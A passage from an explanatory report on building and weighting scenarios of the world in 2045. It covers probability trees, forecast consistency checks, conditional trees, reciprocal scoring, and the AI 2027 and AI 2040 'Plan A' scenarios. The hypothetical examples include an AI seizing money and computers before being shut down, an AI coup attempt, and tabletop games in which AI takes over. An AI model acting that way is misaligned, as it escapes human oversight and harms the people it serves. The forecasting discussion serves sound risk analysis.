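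The number of combinations in a scenario does not measure how likely it is. War occurs in 48 of the 136 combinations, or 35%, but the earlier estimate of its probability was 15%.

Another user might divide the futures differently. A diplomat, for example, might split "Held back" into two scenarios, one where a treaty keeps powerful AI out of use and one where slow factories and cautious regulators do so unintentionally. To keep the total at six, the diplomat could then merge "People still lead" into the scenario without a treaty.

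The five drivers don't cover everything. Molecular manufacturing, with a chance of about 9%, could be a variant of any scenario with fast or explosive AI. An engineered pandemic could interrupt any of the six scenarios, so it needs its own probability and perhaps a short variant of each scenario. Trends that hardly differ between the scenarios, such as population ageing, can go in a shared introduction. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Four GEO Scenarios* (2026), about the world economic order in 2040, has one list of such trends for all four scenarios.

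### How published sets treat rapid AI

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, which the US intelligence community's long-range analysts published in 2021, is probably the best-known set with a horizon of about twenty years. The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040*, the chapter that contains the set, starts from three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other groups engage with the world, and what states give priority to. None of them is about AI. The five scenarios are:

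- **Renaissance of Democracies:** the United States leads a revival of open democracies.
- **A World Adrift:** China is the leading state but does not dominate, and many countries ignore international rules.
- **Competitive Coexistence:** the United States and China trade, prosper and compete for leadership.
- **Separate Silos:** globalisation has broken down into self-sufficient blocs.
- **Tragedy and Mobilization:** after a global food catastrophe, the European Union and China lead a coalition to transform the world economy.

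The National Intelligence Council left out rapid AI progress early in building its scenarios. According to its *Foreword*, the analysts first projected the forces they thought they could forecast with reasonable confidence, then built the scenarios from the remaining uncertainties. They put technology in the first group. The council's *Structural Forces* therefore forecasts that AI will be mainstream by 2040, with people and machines working together in many jobs. It mentions that AGI may arrive and lists "runaway AI" among low-probability risks.

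That view was common in 2021, but it now makes the set a poor guide to 2045. All five scenarios fit most easily into "People still lead", and slow AI has only about a 15% chance. The council's political ideas remain useful, since rival blocs or a revival of democracy could also occur with much more capable AI, but someone would have to rewrite the stories to include such AI.

NATO used surveys of its experts, workshops and published research to identify six trends for 2025 to 2045, but it doesn't offer alternative futures. One trend is a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology. NATO discusses AGI in only one sentence of that chapter, where it writes that AGI, if developed, would have even more revolutionary effects on research than today's generative AI. Planners can use a list of trends to notice a neglected subject, but not to test how a plan would perform if one trend moved ten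 times as fast as the others. NATO itself advises leaders to consider several scenarios.

Of these four publications, only the Centre for Future Generations' set uses the pace of AI progress as one of its two main variables. The other variable is whether one developer dominates or several compete. The five scenarios, each with two endings, are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. Events in them include an intelligence explosion, a war over Taiwan and a loss of human control.

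| Set | Horizon | What separates the futures | Place of very rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | 2040 | Global challenges, and how states respond | A low-probability risk |
| UK Ministry of Defence | 2055 | Who holds power, and whether they cooperate | Not an axis of the grid |
| NATO | 2045 | Nothing, since it describes one set of trends | One conditional sentence about AGI |
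| Centre for Future Generations | Around 2030 | Pace of AI, and how many developers lead | Central to the set |

The Centre's stories stop in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so they cover the arrival of very capable AI but little of the long adjustment that a forecast of 2045 has to describe. In one of them, Plateau, AI progress levels off by late 2026 because developers run short of good data and investors lose interest, but progress actually sped up that year. A set of scenarios for 2045 can still include one with slow AI progress, but its plateau now has to come later and needs a different explanation.

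### Generating scenarios with software

A workshop usually considers only a few drivers, and few organisations have the resources to repeat it whenever the world changes. Polyscene is a program meant to help with both problems. It uses automated planning, an older branch of AI in which a program searches for sequences of permitted actions. It does not rely on stories written by a language model, which Abdelwahed and colleagues say often read smoothly but contradict themselves.

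The analyst describes the current situation, the actors, what each of them wants, and which events can happen under which conditions. A program then searches all chains of events up to a chosen length. It rejects a chain if the events contradict each other, if an actor does something for no reason, if nothing the user cares about has changed by the end, or if the chain ends in the outcome the user already expects. It returns one story for each different ending.

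Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's problem in 1972. The drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. There are 14 possible chains of at most three events, including one in which nothing happens. Only two pass every test. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importing country's economy grows.

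They also tested the program on real events. Using data on six countries as of 1 January 2021 and at most five events per story, it produced scenarios in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had actually gone to war, and none of the other ten had. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But random choice is easy to beat, since anyone following the news in 2021 could have named some of the most hostile pairs. The researchers also wrote the program's rules after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced the rules.

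In a second test, about shipping routes, the program's scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but did not include the factory stoppages of January 2024.

For 2045, the program's main limitation is that it can't include an event that nobody has written into it. Describing twenty years of rapid AI progress would also take many more than five events. If the scenarios will be given probabilities, the analyst has to switch off the rule against expected outcomes. In the Shell example, that rule removes a united cartel in a peaceful region, which was the standard projection at the time. A program like this may be most useful for checking a set of scenarios that people have already built, because it will list possible endings they didn't think of.

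### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

The evidence that scenarios help people forecast or decide better is limited. Planners hope that scenarios will counter tunnel vision, in which people consider only familiar futures, and anchoring, in which they stay too close to their first assumption. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed. Shell's experience in 1973 is encouraging, but people retell it because it went well, and nobody knows what Shell's managers would have done without the scenarios.

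Editions of *Global Trends* published before COVID-19 warned of new diseases and even imagined a pandemic, but the National Intelligence Council admits that it had not fully understood how disruptive one could be. A scenario can be broadly correct and still leave readers unprepared if nobody works out its consequences in detail.

Working through scenarios in detail can also make them seem too likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported experiments in which experts considered many detailed scenarios for a country's future. They came to see more and more of the possibilities as likely, until their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. Scenarios are therefore safer for finding neglected possibilities and testing plans than for judging probabilities. A forecaster who wants probabilities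 should estimate them for the whole set together, preferably before anyone writes the stories.

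## Giving the scenarios probabilities

Many people who build scenarios refuse to give them probabilities, and climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether scenarios should have them. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the six scenarios for 2045 first needs to answer the objections.

### The argument over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It called them equally sound and gave none a probability. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that a sensible response to global warming must start with an estimate of how likely it is. If experts declined to estimate the odds, he argued, politicians would make their own guesses with less knowledge.

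Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of a physical event from repeated measurements, but future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. They feared that probabilities based on expert opinion would make the uncertainty look smaller than it was.

Nobody can measure the probabilities of such scenarios, but when writers leave them out, readers may still supply their own. Someone who gets five scenarios without odds may well treat them as equally likely. If four of the five describe high emissions, that reader will put the chance of high emissions at 80%, even if the writers included four versions only because the differences interested them.

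The argument returned over RCP8.5, the highest of four emission pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. Its designers meant it as the upper end of what might happen without climate policy, but many studies presented it as "business as usual". In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) published the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment and dropped emissions that high. They called such emissions "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions (quoted in Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). Donald Trump responded that the IPCC had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

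Trump treated RCP8.5, an exploratory scenario, as a failed forecast. Many researchers had encouraged that reading by presenting it as the expected future. Giving the scenario even rough odds in 2011 would have made both mistakes harder to make. Pielke, a longstanding critic of how researchers used RCP8.5, notes that the new high scenario is meant for exploration and not as a reference case.

Calling a scenario implausible is also a judgement about probability. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains that modellers use a handful of scenarios to span a wide range of plausible outcomes. To set the limits of that range, they need some idea of how unlikely an outcome must be before they exclude it.

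Grübler and Nakicenovic still have a point. Emissions stayed below RCP8.5 partly because of governments' choices, so the scenario's retirement doesn't prove that it was always far-fetched. Warming could also still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. A forecaster who drops an extreme value for a driver such as emissions shouldn't automatically drop the extreme outcome too.

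### Should AI scenarios have them?

Some of the objections are stronger for AI than for the climate. Superintelligence has no base rate, and informed estimates of the chance that people lose control of AI range from about 3% to 50%, so a single number may mostly reflect whom the forecaster asked. A published forecast can also change the outcome, for example if a government reads that an AI race is 80% likely and decides to start early. Readers may also ignore a scenario labelled 5% even if it is the one they most need to prepare for.

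Planners with limited money still need rough odds. Without them, the most gripping scenario is likely to get the most attention. Numbers also make disagreements easier to examine. If one person gives loss of control a 20% chance and another gives it 3%, they can compare their reasoning step by step and find where they disagree.

A forecast of 2045 should include probabilities, along with a table of how much they change under other informed views. It shouldn't assign probabilities to its users' own decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty on AI, because users need conditional forecasts of what would happen under each choice. Someone who only wants to check that a plan would work in every scenario can leave the probabilities out.

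### Building a probability tree

The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything the forecaster considers possible. The six scenarios built earlier meet the first condition.

The scenarios don't quite cover everything, so the forecaster should reserve some probability for futures that nobody has described. The US National Intelligence Council's 2021 set had no scenario with very rapid AI progress, and anyone who had divided 100% among its five scenarios would have given that outcome no probability. In this example, the remainder is 5%. It covers the combinations excluded as implausible, such as slow AI with near-total diffusion, and surprises that would make the questions meaningless.

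A tree of questions divides the other 95%, and each probability in it assumes the earlier answers. The tree starts with the pace of AI because that affects all the later answers. The 15% for slow AI comes from the earlier estimate. The other numbers are judgements, chosen to agree with the earlier totals of 20% for a loss of human control and 15% for a great-power war.

| Question, in order | Yes, if AI is slow (15%) | Yes, if AI is fast or explosive (85%) |
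|---|---|---|
| Have people lost control? | 3% | 23% |
| If not, have the great powers fought? | 10% | 15% |
| If not, does one group dominate? | Ruled out | 20% |
| If not, is diffusion near-total? | Ruled out | 40% |

The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities along its branch. "Machine economy" requires fast or explosive AI, no loss of control, no war, no dominant group and near-total diffusion:

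0.95 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.17, or 17%

If a scenario appears on both sides of the tree, the forecaster adds the two products. "After the war" gets 1.4% from the futures with slow AI and 9.3% from the others, or about 11% in total.

The next table shows the results for all six scenarios. The last two columns change the chance of losing control from 23% to 3%, which is close to the superforecasters' view, and 50%, which is Christiano's estimate for the fastest possible development, respectively.

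| Scenario | Main estimate | With a 3% chance of losing control | With a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of human hands | 19% | 3% | 41% |
| After the war | 11% | 13% | 7% |
| One winner | 11% | 13% | 7% |
| People still lead | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Held back | 25% | 32% | 16% |
| Machine economy | 17% | 21% | 11% |
| Remainder | 5% | 5% | 5% |

(The last two columns add up to 99% because of rounding.)

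"Held back" is the most likely scenario in the main estimate, but in the last column it is much less likely than "Out of human hands". The answer about diffusion also matters a lot. If the chance of near-total diffusion were 60% instead of 40%, the probability of "Machine economy" would be 25% and that of "Held back" would be 17%. The other answers matter less, so a forecaster with limited time should work on these two.

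Multiplying the answers on a branch also compounds their errors. If each of five answers is a tenth too low, the result is 41% too low, since 0.9⁵ is 0.59. Forecasters easily make this mistake because they forget that each answer assumes the earlier ones. Near-total diffusion, for instance, is more likely given fast AI and no war. One way to catch the error is to have someone who hasn't seen the tree estimate each scenario directly, and then discuss any large differences.

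The branches also don't show what would happen if somebody changed one of the answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more deaths in futures with a mask mandate than in futures without one, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Similarly, futures with an AI treaty might be more dangerous than average if governments would sign one only after a disaster. Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same at first.

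### Checking that the numbers fit together

Nobody can check these probabilities against 2045 yet, but anyone can check them against each other. Four rules catch most mistakes:

- The scenarios and the remainder add up to 100%.
- A scenario is never more likely than an event it requires. "After the war", at 11%, is below the 15% for war.
- An event is at least as likely to happen by 2045 as by 2040.
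- An overall forecast agrees with the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities.

The total probability of war also includes wars in futures where people lose control. If the chance of war in those futures is 20%, they add about 4 percentage points to the 11% for "After the war". The total is then about 15%, as it should be.

The last rule needs some care when the forecasts are medians. The survey of economists by Karger and colleagues, described earlier, shows why. These are the economists' answers on labour force participation in the three AI scenarios:

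| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Median forecast of participation in 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

The weighted average is

(0.386 × 59.2) + (0.474 × 57.0) + (0.140 × 55.0) = 57.6%

The economists' median overall forecast was 58.3%, 0.7 percentage points higher than the calculated figure. For 2030, the same calculation gives 60.8%, and the overall forecast was 61.0%.

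These gaps can arise without any of the economists making a mistake. A forecaster's overall mean must equal the weighted average of their means for each scenario, but the same rule doesn't hold for medians. Suppose a forecaster gives slow progress an 80% chance and rapid progress a 20% chance, and is sure that participation would be 60% under slow progress and 40% under rapid progress. The weighted average is 56%, but the forecaster's median is 60%, because that outcome has more than half of the probability.

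Combining several people's answers can also create a gap between the overall forecast and the weighted average of the scenario forecasts, even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three economists all expect participation of 60% after slow progress and 50% after rapid progress. Two of them give rapid progress a 10% chance and the third gives it 70%. If they report means, their overall forecasts are 59%, 59% and 53%, and the median is 59%. But weighting the two scenarios by the average probability of rapid progress, 30%, gives 57%. Karger and colleagues likewise report average probabilities but median forecasts.

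One person's overall median must still lie between the lowest and highest of their medians for the separate scenarios. Karger and colleagues asked experts who broke this looser rule to reconsider, and left out the answers that still broke it. For participation in 2050, they kept the forecasts of 60 of the 69 economists. They didn't ask members of the public to reconsider, and kept only 258 of their 401 forecasts.

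Inconsistent forecasts are evidently common, but correcting them moved the economists' median only from 58.8% to 58.3%. Such mistakes partly cancel out in a large group, but not for a single forecaster, who should therefore check every number.

### Finding the questions that would change the forecast

Some events in the next few years would change a forecast of 2045 much more than others. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way to find them, called conditional trees. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, applied it to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It works roughly like this:

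1. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of the long-run event.
2. The expert names an earlier event that is reasonably likely, with at least a 10% chance, and would change that probability a lot.
3. The expert gives a new probability, assuming the earlier event has happened, and then repeats the exercise for later dates.
4. Question writers turn each event into a question with a clear answer.
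5. Forecasters estimate how likely a "yes" is, and what they would believe about the long-run event after a "yes" and after a "no".

The last step gives the question's value of information, or how much a person expects the answer to change their mind. McCaslin and colleagues use a more elaborate formula, but the average size of the change conveys the idea.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of losing control of AI by 2045 at 20%. The forecaster also sees a 25% chance that a developer will have to shut down an AI that has been seizing money and computers. Learning that this had happened would raise the 20% to 44%, and learning that it had not would lower it to 12%. The expected size of the change is 0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 8, or 12 percentage points. An attempted AI coup would raise the estimate to 90%, but the forecaster gives it only a 1% chance. Learning that there had been no attempt would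 hardly lower the estimate, so the expected change is 1.4 points. Asking about the shutdown is therefore far more useful, even though a coup attempt would be more dramatic.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions based on their answers. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. The team compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance alone (*p* = 0.025).

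The best question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively. On average, the superforecasters expected the answer to resolve 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction. The second-best question, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would seriously restrict many people's lives by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best popular question scored 0.28%. The best questions from conditional trees were therefore much more informative than the popular ones, but even the top one would leave almost 94% of the uncertainty unresolved.

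The popular questions were also fairly easy to beat, since nobody had chosen them for how informative they were about extinction. There were only eight forecasters, and some of their answers were snap judgements. People may be wrong about how they would change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this once the questions start to resolve in 2030.

Both groups found concrete harms from AI informative, but the experts put more weight than the superforecasters on whether developers had given AI the right goals. A forecaster should therefore interview people on both sides of a dispute. McCaslin and colleagues found the full process very laborious and recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each. These shorter interviews would suit most forecasts of 2045.

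### Scoring forecasts before the answer arrives

Until someone can score forecasts of 2045, forecasters can't learn from their mistakes, and users can't tell which forecasters to trust. Prizes for accuracy are a weak incentive, since $1,000 paid in twenty years is worth only about $380 today at 5% interest. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) identifies slow feedback and the shortage of good short-run proxies as obstacles to forecasting the gravest risks. The Forecasting Research Institute is still trying to develop ways to reward truthful long-run forecasts (*About FRI*).

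Reciprocal scoring, the method used to set rewards in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. People who expect the other group to work carefully should do best by forecasting as accurately as they can, because the other group will probably reach a similar answer.

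In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, people scored in this way were as accurate as people scored on what actually happened. Both groups were more accurate than a third group that wasn't scored. The researchers had to use questions whose answers they could check, so the experiment can't show that the method works equally well over twenty years.

Reciprocal scoring can fail if everyone settles on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could win by all saying zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they can win only by doing it too. Organisers therefore need forecasters with strong reputations.

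The method can also penalize a forecaster for knowing more than the others. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an important article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance is higher when people miss the article for the same reason, such as being unable to read the language it is in.

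A belief shared by the whole group is a bigger problem for AI forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, someone who correctly expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 would have earned more by predicting the superforecasters' 2.3%. Reciprocal scoring is therefore safer when the two groups include people with different views and backgrounds, though they may then find each other harder to predict.

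Organisers can instead ask short-run proxy questions, such as what AI will be able to do by 2028, and give more weight to the people who answer them well. This tests forecasts against real events, but *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck reliably. If most of the questions depend on the pace of AI, one wrong assumption about it can lead to many wrong answers, so the questions should also cover subjects such as wars, drug trials and energy prices.

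People who forecast well over two years may not forecast well over twenty, and in the 2022 tournament neither side of the dispute over long-run risk was more accurate on short-run questions. Proxy questions are more useful for checking specific inputs to a forecast. For example, someone who keeps underestimating how fast companies build robots should probably raise their estimate of diffusion in 2045.

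Consistency checks can produce a score the same day, for example by counting how often a forecaster breaks the rules about totals and dates. They are good at exposing carelessness, but consistent forecasts can all be wrong together. They also don't show which number to change. Suppose someone gives a loss of control a 20% chance overall, but only 3% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is faster. If slow progress has a 15% chance, those two estimates give an overall chance of about 9%. Cutting the overall estimate to 9% would fix the inconsistency, and so would raising the 10% to 23%, which would keep the overall estimate at 20%. The forecaster has to choose between them using the evidence behind each number.

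## Writing a scenario out year by year and testing it

Assigning a 17% chance to a "Machine economy" in 2045 doesn't explain how the world would get there from 2026. Writing the scenario out year by year does, and it often shows that the scenario requires something its author hadn't thought of. The risk is that each added detail makes the story more convincing even though it also makes it less likely.

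### What a story adds to a table of drivers

In the earlier example, the number of robots doubles every year and reaches two billion in 2045. That means there are about 60 million in 2040, and factories have to build a billion in the last year. If each robot uses 500 watts on average, together they use 1,000 gigawatts in 2045, more than a quarter of the world's current electricity use, and half of that demand is added in the last year. This problem is easy to miss when a table just says "near-total diffusion". Someone writing the scenario year by year has to explain in the entry for 2041 who is building the power stations, or else reduce the number of robots.

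Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, has been writing year-by-year scenarios since 2021. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026), he said that writing out a possibility can make it look less plausible, because the story has plot holes he can't fix, or more plausible, because each step makes sense. It can also raise new questions. He only thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and how companies would try to control those answers, when his story reached that point.

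Kokotajlo (2021) observes in *What 2026 looks like* that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events unfold from past to future. Backcasting has the same weakness, so a forecaster who has used it to find a path should also write forwards from today without aiming at any of the six scenarios. If several drafts written this way never come near "One winner", the 11% probability given to it may be too high.

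### How the authors of AI 2027 worked

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and repeated the process. After writing an ending in which companies race ahead and AI takes over, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems, and more than 100 people commented on the scenario.

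The story includes numbers for each period, which readers can check against each other. At the end of 2026, for example, AI uses 33 of America's 1,340 gigawatts of generating capacity, or 2.5%. Up to that point, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up its own development, and the authors considered their guesses for that period much less reliable. They thought progress from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats people at everything could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

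The title also shows a difficulty with writing a single story. At publication, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. This is possible because the most likely year may have only a modest probability, with the rest spread over many later years. Readers who took 2027 as the median date therefore expected AGI sooner than the authors did.

### AI 2040: Plan A

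In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, this time describing what it thinks should happen. In it, Larsen, Dean and four colleagues recommend a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Most of what follows the deal in the scenario is meant as a prediction of its effects.

Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this story. With it, events go roughly as follows:

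| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027–28 | AI disrupts more professions but still needs human managers. It becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal, and new training stops for about six months while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a limit on AI's abilities that both countries raise together |
| 2033 | Every American starts to receive a "citizens' dividend" |
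| Mid-2030s | AI matches top human experts, and both countries pause again to learn how to make it trustworthy |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | Governments give AI the final say over a few critical matters, and superintelligence follows |

Kokotajlo sets out the deal's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first is to ban the rapid feedback loop in which AI improves itself. The second is to make companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI. The third is to let many companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly. The fourth is to make progress reversible by having China build its new data centres in Canada and America build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each side would then have to destroy its chips or see its rival seize them.

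Neither country has to trust the other. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains that inspectors could find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records show where the others went. The team calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The authors compare *Plan A* with four other choices that an American president might face:

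| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D ("do nothing") | Lets its companies race each other and China as fast as they can |
| C ("burn the lead") | Adds safety rules, but only ones that cost a few months, so that it stays ahead of China |
| B | Does the same, and sabotages Chinese AI to gain more time |
| A | Makes a verified deal to develop AI slowly and openly |
| S ("shut it all down") | Makes a deal to stop developing more capable AI |

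They take Plan S seriously but reject it, mainly because they think treaties don't last, and a race that restarts after twenty years of better chips could be faster and more dangerous than today's. Kokotajlo says he would find something closer to Plan S much stronger if he became convinced such deals could hold for decades.

### The economy in Plan A

Even the "slow" path has extremely fast growth, which reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33 before governments limit it to one doubling a year. The AI Futures Project apparently expects world output to grow about 200-fold in the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on its announcement. (The footnote has "200x orders of magnitude", which is evidently a slip.) Growth of 200-fold in ten years averages 70% a year, which is consistent with the other two figures. At the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation,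 output would grow only about fivefold in the same time.

The dividend is harder to reconcile with output that can only double each year. Alexander reports that it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase, while output could grow only fourfold. To pay $1.6 million each in 2035, America would have to produce at least that much per person, and so at least $400,000 per person in 2033, more than four times today's level. At that minimum, the dividend would grow from about 6% of output to all of it. The dollar amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation, and the two series may use different prices, which could explain the mismatch. Readers could not have noticed it if the scenario had described growth only as "very rapid".

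*Plan A* is also hard to place among the six scenarios for 2045. Through the 2030s it resembles "Machine economy". But in 2040 AI systems are given control of the nuclear missiles, among other things, and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Human leaders in both countries still decide ordinary policy. If people can no longer overrule the AI on matters like the missiles, the definition used earlier would put this future in "Out of human hands", although *Plan A* presents it as a success. A forecaster would need to decide before 2045 whether a voluntary handover counts as losing control.

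### Objections and replies

The authors give *Plan A*, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the team gives the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening before superhuman AI arrives. If the chance of a deal is 10%, the chance of one that holds is therefore about 5%.

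Many critics think superintelligence is at least decades away, so the plan would impose huge burdens for little benefit. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone with that forecast should oppose the plan. The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will progress, so evidence about its pace should change minds on both sides.

Others accept the premise but worry about the proposed remedy. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, considers controls on computing power authoritarian. Kokotajlo replies that the plan has no global regulator, since each country regulates its own companies, and that openness and competition make it harder for anyone to seize power. His reply addresses the concern about world government better than the concern about what each national government might do with its new powers.

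Some doubt that China would sign a deal that keeps it behind. Alexander answers that China is already losing the race, so a slowdown would help it. Mowshowitz accepts that a deal acceptable to both sides would be hard to find, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until they were signed. Getting America to agree may be just as difficult. In the story, America chooses wisely while every other country follows its own interests, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* points out that this doesn't explain where the political will would come from.

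Tom Davidson worries that the plan creates "dry tinder". Data centres keep growing during the slowdown, so if the deal fails, the race resumes with far more computing power. The proposed remedy is to destroy the new chips, so the plan depends on governments actually destroying some of the most valuable property in the world during a crisis.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that publishing all research would spread an efficient new algorithm to everyone, and wanted restrictions on researchers instead. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though he would consider them if they had enough political support. Another participant added that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could secretly run it.

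The researcher Richard Ngo calls the story selectively optimistic, because readers can't tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Kokotajlo concedes that the team could have been clearer. For example, the team recommends paying a dividend and would prefer that foreigners eventually receive as much as Americans, but in the story foreigners get less because the team thinks that is what would happen. Ngo also suggested removing the dates, since people fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz disagrees, and for a forecast he is clearly right, because without dates nobody could check the numbers or grade the result.

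Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks America should regulate its own companies before approaching China, partly because that would make its offer more credible and partly because the negotiations might otherwise take too long.

### Scenario scrutiny

*Plan A* also demonstrates a technique from AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which proposes that anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests.

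Writing the scenario out changed *Plan A*. The authors wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before AI could replace the best programmers. When they wrote this down, they realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this work became one of their priorities in real life.

Other policies do worse. Suppose Congress makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause, and a company then discovers that its best system may be untrustworthy while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company will probably carry on, because a lawsuit years later matters less to it than losing the race. Liability could still prevent smaller harms, but it wouldn't solve this problem. Retraining workers also fails if AI can learn their new jobs too.

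A good story is necessary but not enough. The AI Futures Project compares it to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should demand but which doesn't win the contract by itself. One reader warned that leaders don't always follow their country's interests, and that a personal insult on television might change policy more than any calculation would. Writers can allow for this by testing a plan against at least one erratic leader.

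Tabletop exercises test a scenario against other people's choices. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100. Most start without a deal, and they usually end with superintelligent AI powerful enough to take over easily. About ten started with both governments already interested in something like *Plan A*, and these went much better on average. But in one, the players limited computing power without opening up the research. They learned little about making AI safe, and after a few years a new administration removed the limits and AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls something similar happening about twice.

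These games are useful for finding failures like that one. But they are weak evidence about how often each outcome would happen, because the same team designed them all and the person playing the AI often decides whether it is trustworthy.

### Other long narratives

Kokotajlo wrote two accounts of the future in 2021. *What 2026 looks like* is a year-by-year story that starts in 2022. The other is a list of things that would probably be true in 2040 if there were no singularity, such as cheap satellite internet everywhere and a 3D-printing factory in most cities. Nothing in the list forces the items to fit together, but they are easier to check one by one. For example, Kokotajlo originally expected energy to become about ten times cheaper. He revised the entry after a reader pointed out that delivery makes up 44% of the cost of electricity, so even free solar panels would make it only 2.3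 times cheaper.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, took another approach in *The next decades might be wild* (2022). He started from an estimate that enough computing power for transformative AI would be available in about 2036, then described, decade by decade, what living through that might be like. This helps people who find a median date too abstract, but the story depends on the estimate.

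Rudolf Laine's *A history of the future, 2025-2040* gives politics and the economy a larger role. Readers of a detailed story can notice implications its author didn't spell out. One reader argued that if AI companies escaped nationalisation and controlled the robots, they would have effectively replaced the American government. An author can respond to such a comment by adding the takeover to the story or explaining what prevents it.

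The Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest is the closest of these to a forecast of 2045, but its rules fixed the most important answers in advance. Every entry had to describe a world in which AGI had existed for at least five years, the great powers were in an uneasy balance, there had been no major war or global catastrophe, and the future looked bright. Entrants had to supply a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for each year, as well as short stories about daily life.

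The required timeline was a good idea because it made entrants explain how their world came about. But the rules allow only the "Held back" and "Machine economy" scenarios, which have a combined chance of 42% in the main estimate, so a hundred entries that all describe a peaceful 2045 are no evidence that 2045 will be peaceful.

### What the oldest story got right and wrong

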